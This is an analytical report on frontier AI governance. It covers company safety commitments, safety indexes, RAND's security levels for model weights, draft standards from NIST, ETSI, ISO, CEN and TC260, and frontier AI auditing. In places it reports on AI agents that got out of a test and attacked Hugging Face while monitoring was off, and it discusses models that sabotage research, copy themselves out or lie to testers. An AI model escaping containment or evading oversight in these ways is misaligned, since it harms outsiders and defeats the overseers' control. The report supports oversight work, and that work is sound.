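In some cases, companies said they had kept a promise and the researchers disagreed. Meta counted its public releases about its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit for sharing only if the information went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not get the point because it did not say the programme covered its AI systems. Both decisions seem fair, and they illustrate why it is risky to let a company certify its own compliance.

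Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-generated content, largely because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and rewards for finding flaws account for only two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much in a company's score. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google, but OpenAI would stay first and Apple last. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any company's exact percentage.

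### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. Its summer edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. They graded each company in the areas they knew, and each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

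| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades deserve little weight. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, so part of any change may come from the index itself. xAI's drop from fourth place to seventh is harder to attribute to these factors. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and for the first time the company did not return the institute's survey.

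The index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their commitments. A developer could keep every White House and Seoul commitment and still get a low grade, because the index also covers things companies never promised. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and no company scored above D+ for it. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

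Outsiders also cannot recalculate the grades under different assumptions, because reviewers chose their own weightings within each area and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledged that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it could not assess their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Two separate attempts to grade these companies have therefore lacked the same information about security.

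The index's one finding directly relevant to the Seoul commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In some cases, they made the pause depend on what competitors did. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, with no exception based on competitors' actions.

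It is harder to say whether the four companies have broken that promise, because they set their own thresholds and the Seoul commitments let them revise their approach if they explain why in public, as Anthropic did at length when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A clear breach would require a company to admit that a model had passed its threshold for intolerable risk, that its safeguards were inadequate, and that it was going ahead anyway. A company under pressure is more likely to move the threshold or judge its safeguards sufficient, and the Seoul commitments leave both decisions to the company.

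## Security standards for model weights and AI agents

The public record of voluntary commitments has the least detail on the protection of model weights. Many technology companies can show customers a security certificate, but the common certificates do not show whether a state-backed attacker could steal a model. A standard can show this only if it specifies the kind of attacker a developer must defend against.

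### What ordinary certificates cover

Business customers often ask a supplier for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that adopts it assesses its own risks, decides which ones to accept, and chooses controls for the rest. A certification body then audits whether the company has a system for doing this and follows it. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

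Both are outside checks, and they catch a common failure, a good rule that nobody follows. But the company has a large say in which systems the auditor examines, and neither document specifies an attacker that the controls must stop. An auditor could correctly confirm that managers review access to the weights every quarter, even if 500 people have access. A company could also accept the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence service and still get its certificate.

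RAND, a US research organisation, reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now tend to let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable where a breach mainly costs the company money. It is a problem where a breach could harm the public, because companies can have very different ideas of what "secure" means.

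Certificates are still useful. Compliance with SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive information, is one of several dozen items in RAND's third level. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a federal purchasing clause that took effect in October 2026 lets contractors cite existing audit and certification material as evidence that a subcontractor can handle government data.

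### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing an employee, and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level at which the attacker had a realistic chance of using that method, then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

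| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, encryption, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few routes to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
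| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

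Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. State-backed attackers appear only at levels 4 and 5, and the same intelligence agency can fall under either. Level 4 covers operations that attackers can run more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the few to which a leading state gives top priority. The level a company needs therefore depends partly on how much a government wants its model.

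Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company that guards its main data centre well can still lose the weights through a forgotten copy elsewhere. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals, however well, could have no defence against those eight.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but less so about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has measured how well they work. RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but they give companies and governments a common vocabulary, which the certificates do not provide.

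The scale also covers only the theft of weights. A rival who learned how a company trains its models might not need to steal the weights, and such knowledge can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate five-level scale for protecting this knowledge, based on 44 methods of attack.

### Later work on level 5

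In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The scale's creators have since proposed a national programme to reach it, in an essay for the US think tank IFP. The most detailed later work is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit effort began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

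It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, a developer would do its research on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are large. A one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy over a link carrying one megabit per second. Some of RAND's experts had called such limits very useful, while others had said they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

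Security at this level would require larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues did not know whether private vetting of employees could ever be good enough without government help, or whether anyone could reliably detect training data that an attacker had poisoned. They also noted that makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' security features to withstand physical attack.

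No recognised standards body has adopted the draft, so despite its title it is not a technical standard in the usual sense. Its acknowledgements thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but state that this does not imply endorsement. The draft is also weak on verification. It applies the building rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence, but has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the rooms. A customer or regulator would have little reason to accept this self-accreditation as support for such a large claim.

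### What developers claim

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security the company put in place for Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3. The company says these controls aim to prevent the theft of model weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's third security level. Insiders are central to RAND's level, but Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy does require protection against insider threats.

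The 2025 report is Anthropic's own account of its safeguards. Before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to involve independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of controls, and tests by expert outside attackers. Those are the right kinds of checks, but an outsider would need to see the results and know who did the work before relying on them.

Much less is known about security at developers in general. In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the security level developers had reached was not publicly stated, so she gave her own estimate. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that kept weights there would not meet RAND's level 2, which allows them only on servers. She did not name a company, and practice may have improved since then.

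### Checking a claim of level 3

Suppose a company announces that its weights are "protected to level 3". Before accepting this, an outsider would need to see:

- Which scale the company means, and which attackers it has left out.
- Which models and settings the claim covers. RAND distinguishes training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs. Good security in one of these settings proves little about the others.
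- An inventory of every copy of the weights, including those at cloud providers and other partners.
- How many people can reach the weights, what they can do with them, and who has to approve it. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number down to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.
- Records showing that the controls ran continuously for several months. A SOC 2 Type 2 report could supply part of this, if it covered the right systems.
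- The findings of a well-funded, elite outside team that tried to steal the weights. RAND's benchmark gives the team access to the system's design and code, and has it test what an insider could do. The outsider would also need proof that the company fixed whatever the team found.
- A list of RAND's level 3 measures that the company has not adopted, with an argument that its alternatives stop the same attackers.
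- The date of the assessment, the name of the assessor and who paid, and which changes to the company's systems would call for a new one.

The company could not safely publish all of this, since the inventory and the team's findings would help a thief. It could let an assessor read everything and publish a short conclusion with the scale, scope, exceptions and date. Readers would still have to trust the assessor, but that would be far better than relying on the company's word.

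A favourable conclusion would give the company good evidence of security against criminals and its own staff, but not proof. RAND defines a level 3 system as one that can "likely" thwart such attackers, and its experts disagreed about some of the measures. The conclusion would not show that the company could stop an intelligence agency, because level 3 is not meant to cover that threat.

### Official security documents

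The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies and many of their suppliers use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper for a set of AI overlays in August 2025 and planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, an annotated outline for discussion before that draft.

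The outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, so it is of little use to a frontier developer. The overlay for AI developers is more relevant, but NIST has only proposed it. In early December 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed no draft overlay. The latest update, from October, changed the project's name after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST (2025) had said that related work to match its controls with guidance for developers depended on resources. NIST also says that even when the overlays are finished, organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

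ETSI, which writes many of Europe's telecommunications standards, has already published a European Standard for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. It builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An earlier version from April 2025 had 13 principles and 72 trackable requirements, as SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) reported. The current standard covers dangers specific to AI, including poisoned data and hidden instructions in the material a model reads, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

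A list of trackable requirements gives an auditor something to check, which most company frameworks do not. But a baseline for AI systems in general is unlikely to be strict enough for a model that foreign governments want to steal. The baseline also seems to have no special legal force in the EU, since the Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

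US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, deals more directly with state-backed theft. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover risks from insiders and supply chains, as well as tampering and theft, and the security it requires must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. This is close to RAND's approach, because the requirements depend on who is likely to attack.

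Under Section 1513, the department must also weigh the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. The section covers the weights of models the department acquires, but not those of models a developer keeps for its own research. That is a serious gap if Thiergart and colleagues are right that the value of frontier models will increasingly come from internal use.

Congress required a progress report on the framework by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explained. There is no clear sign that the department has published the framework. The law firm cited the Pentagon's existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity as a discouraging precedent. Congress called for that scheme in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department finalised it only in autumn 2025. The new framework must extend such schemes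 where feasible, which might save time.

A separate provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency probably knows more than any developer about how such attacks work. But the guidance will not bind companies, and the agency may classify it, which would keep the public from using it to judge a developer's security.

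### Keeping agents within scope

All these documents deal mainly with people trying to break in. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI's own agents got out of a test and attacked another company. RAND's levels barely cover that danger. A developer could protect its weights well enough for level 4 and still run its agents in a poorly isolated test environment. An agent that gets out can do a lot of harm even if nobody copies the weights.

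Some defences against people stealing a model also protect against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. On their isolated network, an agent would have no internet connection to misuse, and the limit on outgoing data would slow a model as much as it would slow a human thief. AI models would run experiments in confined environments away from the weights. But the first draft leaves measures specifically for misaligned AI to later versions.

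Complete isolation also has drawbacks. An agent that does useful work for customers needs access to their files and often to the internet, and a developer learns less from a test of hacking ability if the targets are unrealistic. Most agents will therefore need permissions that someone has to set and enforce.

So far, developers have dealt with this through policies they can change on their own, such as the monitoring and containment rules OpenAI adopted after the summer of 2026.

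NIST has begun work that could lead to a shared specification. Two of its five proposed overlays for SP 800-53 concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Mondaq reported that NIST has also asked for information on how to measure and improve agent security. An overlay would suit the purpose fairly well because SP 800-53 already contains controls for access, network boundaries and monitoring. But NIST's stated focus is protecting the information and users of AI systems, and Hugging Face was not a user or otherwise involved in the test. A specification for agents should therefore explicitly cover harm to outsiders.

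The specification would also need to be concrete, since a promise of "appropriate containment" would be too vague. It could require a developer to list, before a test begins, what an agent may reach, to name the person who can approve exceptions, and to prove that monitoring is running and that somebody will receive the alerts. It could also set a deadline for warning any outsider whose systems an agent has entered. Under a rule like this, an auditor could have seen from the test records that OpenAI had failed to switch on its monitoring in July 2026, without judging how dangerous the models were.

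## What the formal standards bodies have written so far

Recognised standards bodies have worked on AI for several years, though neither the companies' safety frameworks nor RAND's security levels have gone through one. The bodies' main documents describe how a company should organise itself, but mostly leave the company to decide how dangerous a model may become.

### How committees make a standard

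The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. Companies can send experts through these bodies, but only the national bodies vote. An international standard normally goes through six stages:

1. Proposal. National bodies on the committee vote for three months. According to ISO, the project goes ahead if a simple majority approve and at least five actively support it and nominate experts.
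2. Working draft. A working group of experts writes the text.
3. Committee draft. The national bodies comment until they broadly agree.
4. Enquiry. ISO's *Stage codes* allow 12 weeks for a vote on the draft. An older ISO planning guide gives the pass mark: two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against.
5. Approval. The national bodies vote on a final draft, though the committee can sometimes skip this vote.
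6. Publication.

Training material from Standards Norway gives a default timetable of 24 months to reach the enquiry stage and up to 36 months to publish. ISO's older guide also included an accelerated two-year track.

CEN and CENELEC are the equivalent bodies for Europe. A standard that supports an EU law starts with a request from the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists the next steps as drafting, an enquiry, a formal vote and publication. The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

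A national body can also write a standard for its own country. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes broadly the same stages at BSI as at ISO. National bodies also collect opinions on European projects. For example, the British AI committee invited comments on a proposed European guide to the AI Act's standards in BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

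Frontier developers move much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 between May 2024 and August 2025. A committee that began a standard on the day GPT-4o came out and took the full three years would publish it in May 2027. Companies also revise their own rules faster. For example, Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. One clear advantage of the slow procedure is that no developer can loosen a formal standard on its own, the way Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it.

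### Three kinds of standard

A management-system standard lists the processes a company must have. For a motorcycle helmet manufacturer, these might include keeping quality records and investigating complaints. A test-method standard describes how to measure something, such as the shock that gets through a helmet, and would explain how to drop the helmet onto an anvil and where to put the sensor. A performance standard states what result is good enough, such as the greatest shock that may reach the wearer's head.

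ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct its failures. A company can have an outside body certify that it does all this. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certification bodies (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Governance Handbook*).

ISO/IEC 23894 also concerns process, but it offers only guidance on managing AI risks, so companies cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US agency NIST in January 2023, most closely resembles ISO/IEC 23894. It groups good practice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk a company should tolerate. NIST consulted widely but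 issued the framework itself, so it is not a formal standard in the ISO sense.

None of these three documents is a test-method or performance standard. ISO and IEC do have test-method documents for simpler systems, such as one on measuring how accurately a classifier sorts its inputs, but that is very different from measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

### A certificate without a threshold

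Suppose two developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates but set different limits on the same test of dangerous biology questions. The first adopts xAI's published limit and releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions. The second sets its limit at 1 in 2. Each writes down its limit, names an executive who decides on releases, keeps the test records and reviews the process every year.

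Each developer then trains a model that answers 30 per cent of the questions. The first has to hold its model back, while the second can release its own. An auditor finds that each company assessed the risk, compared the result with its own criterion and followed its procedure, so both keep their certificates.

The auditor could object if the second developer had no criterion, had ignored it, or had never considered biological misuse. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number that would let the auditor reject a limit of 1 in 2 as too lax. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company had an organised way of managing AI, but a customer could not infer from it which capabilities Anthropic would refuse to release.

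### Company frameworks and risk-management standards

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and safety standards from other fields, including one for medical devices. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard.

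Risk-management standards and safety frameworks have a similar outline. Under a risk-management standard, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with criteria it has set, and treats those that are too high. Under a safety framework, a developer analyses risks mainly by testing its models, uses capability thresholds as the criteria, and treats the risks with safeguards. Both also make senior people responsible and provide for updates.

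The frameworks are weakest in their risk criteria. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure the likelihood and consequences of harm. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but companies rarely explain how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues contrasted this with aviation, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They also found it unclear whether the same level represents the same risk throughout a single framework. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, may represent a larger or smaller risk than its High threshold for biology.

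The frameworks' reliance on model tests and a fixed list of dangers leads to several other gaps. Standards call for a process that can find new risks and a record of what the organisation does not know. The frameworks seldom discuss the limits of their evidence or explain how to combine the results of different tests. Some companies use earlier or comparable models to decide how much testing a new one needs. A medical-device manufacturer that relies on a similar device must first study how the differences could create a hazard, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI developers do the same.

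The standards have gaps, some of which companies' frameworks address. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, but Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks provide for it. Risk-management standards rarely include testing by outsiders, while OpenAI's framework mentions third-party evaluations. The frameworks also describe safeguards that are rare in AI standards, such as misuse filters and staged release. Standards normally start from a product's intended purpose, which is hard to define for a model that millions of people use for different things. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years.

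Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommended combining the two. A future standard should require a developer to:

- make top management responsible and have a separate body oversee it;
- justify each threshold and connect it to the likelihood and severity of harm;
- decide in advance when to call in outside experts, and how much they may examine;
- assess the risk both before and after adding safeguards, and explain how it weighs what remains against any benefits;
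- record who made each decision and on what evidence, and protect staff who report breaches.

These recommendations are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledged that some companies may already do more internally than the published documents they studied show. Nearly all the recommendations concern process, so the second developer in the example above could follow every one and still keep its limit of 1 in 2. But it would have to defend that limit in terms of expected harm, which would make a lax limit easier to criticise.

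### JTC 21 and the European standards

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in 2021 to write European AI standards. Its main task is to write the standards that the Commission requested in May 2023 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The committee missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

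The committee's job was difficult, partly because the Commission made its request more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, noted that the request also required measures to involve small companies and civil society, and that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, said that the standardisation bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

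To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. That concern is serious because wide agreement is the main advantage of a formal standard over a company policy.

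The first result was EN 18286, a management-system standard for providers of AI systems. It went through a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The committee was still working on the other standards.

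EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so another delay by the committee would not automatically give companies more time.

There has also been a dispute over who writes the standards. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant questioned the mix of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A large company can afford to send experts to years of meetings much more easily than a charity can, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who takes part.

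None of this gives frontier developers a standard for their models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It preferred to try out the EU's code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A frontier developer that also sells a recruitment tool could use EN 18286 for that tool, but the standard would not help it decide whether the underlying model is too good at hacking.

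### TC260 and the Chinese documents

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written more directly about catastrophic risks. Its documents differ greatly in legal force. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard* explains that China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended, and that TC260 also issues technical documents that are neither.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a commercial guide, lists four main standards for generative AI services. The only mandatory one is GB 45438-2025, which has governed labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

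TC260 wrote that its draft recommended standard on the security of generative AI services could serve as a reference for the authorities, so a company that ignored the finished version might have trouble with a regulator even though the standard is only recommended. An earlier TC260 technical document on the same subject required testers to put at least 1,000 questions to a service and set a pass mark of 90 per cent acceptable answers. This is a performance standard, but it mainly concerns forbidden content, including political content. A government can decide which answers to forbid without knowing how to measure whether a model could help design a pathogen.

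TC260's most relevant work on frontier risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not a national standard of either kind. The second version, released on 15 September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), this version warns that terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data, and also discusses loss of human control over advanced systems. TC260 had released a third version by 23 September 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published a briefing on it.

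Some of these ideas may yet become standards. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reported that TC260 announced such a group in March 2026. More than 350 people attended the group's meeting in Shanghai in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next one to two years. The report deals mainly with data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

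Another draft sorts AI applications into five security levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and an application's overall grade is the strictest level that applies. China Briefing's *China’s draft standard on AI application security classification* notes that the draft considers physical and ethical harms as well as cybersecurity. The levels apply to uses of AI, so they serve a different purpose from a capability threshold for a model.

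TC260 can also act quickly when it does not need a full national standard. In 2026 it gave the public two weeks to comment on guidelines for AI browsers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice*. ISO's enquiry vote alone takes 12 weeks. Two weeks is enough time for a large company with a legal department to respond, but probably not for a university or a small developer.

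### Whether formal standards are premature

The argument for waiting to write standards is that nobody can yet measure the dangers well enough. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy gave three reasons in their Council on Foreign Relations article. Models soon score so highly on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Published results often omit their uncertainty. And a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since it was issued. Tabassi was previously NIST's chief AI adviser, so the argument does not come from a dislike of standards.

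A bad performance standard could do harm. If a committee chose a biology test in 2026 and published the standard in 2029, developers might by then be training models to pass a test that no longer measured anything useful. Regulators and customers could take the pass as proof of safety. Reviews happen only every five years, so the error could last a long time.

Standards for process and reporting can be written before the science is settled. A standard could require every developer to publish which version of a model it tested, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether the safeguards were on, and how uncertain the result was. Developers could report all of this without agreeing on which score is dangerous. It would also help the science, because researchers could compare results that companies now report in different ways.

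*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from existing risk-management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and finance. A standards committee could start from these criteria, though it might dispute the weights.

The reply is convincing for reporting but somewhat less so for process. The two certified developers show that a company can have excellent procedures and a poor threshold, and a certificate makes the threshold look better than it is. A process standard for frontier AI should therefore at least require developers to publish their thresholds, with reasons, before testing, so that nobody mistakes the certificate for approval of the threshold.

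Even with better measurement, somebody will have to judge how much risk from AI people should bear, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to make that judgement for the public. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rests on a similar judgement about how much risk passengers should bear.

ISO usually takes three years to write a standard, which is another reason to begin before the science is ready. If it waited until 2028 for reliable tests, the standard would appear in 2031. ISO and the IEC can instead publish a technical specification, which is a provisional document for subjects that are still developing, and review it after three years. This would suit test methods for frontier models better than a full standard, provided the committee is willing to withdraw a test once it stops working.

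## Outside auditors and the planned industry self-regulator

Formal standards do not yet set limits on how dangerous a model may be, but outsiders can check what developers say about their models and safeguards. Developers, evaluators and politicians call this auditing, though they use the word for at least three different services.

### Testing, policy checks and certification

A model test examines what a model can do or tends to do. Testers may ask it to write working attack code or check whether it lies to the people running it. The result applies to the version they tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time.

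A policy check compares a company's conduct with its own rules, so a company with weak rules can pass easily. If a safety framework requires the chief executive to approve every release, for example, the reviewer asks to see the approvals. Anthropic has promised an annual check of this kind on its procedures.

In certification, an auditor checks a company against an external standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This makes companies easier to compare, but the auditor can check only what the standard covers.

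The three services would have found different things at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A model test would have confirmed that the models were good at hacking, which OpenAI was already measuring. A certification auditor might have confirmed that the company had a process for handling incidents. A policy check would have had the best chance of finding that monitoring was off, but only if OpenAI's written rules required monitoring during those tests.

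*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding service that combines all three. The auditor would have deep access to non-public information, and would use it to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because strong safeguards on a public product are weak evidence about the safety of an internal research model with wider permissions. A test result can also become misleading within days if engineers relax a filter or give the model a new tool.

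Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and continuously monitor the behaviour of publicly available systems.

### Four levels of assurance

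Auditors can also be more or less sure of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments |
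| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, relevant staff and internal messages |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections |

Suppose a developer claims that monitoring runs during every internal test of an AI agent. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the monitoring policy, interview a few key people and obtain a written statement that staff follow the policy. These steps would reveal a missing policy but probably not a team that had left the monitoring off, because auditors at this level largely take the company's statements at face value.

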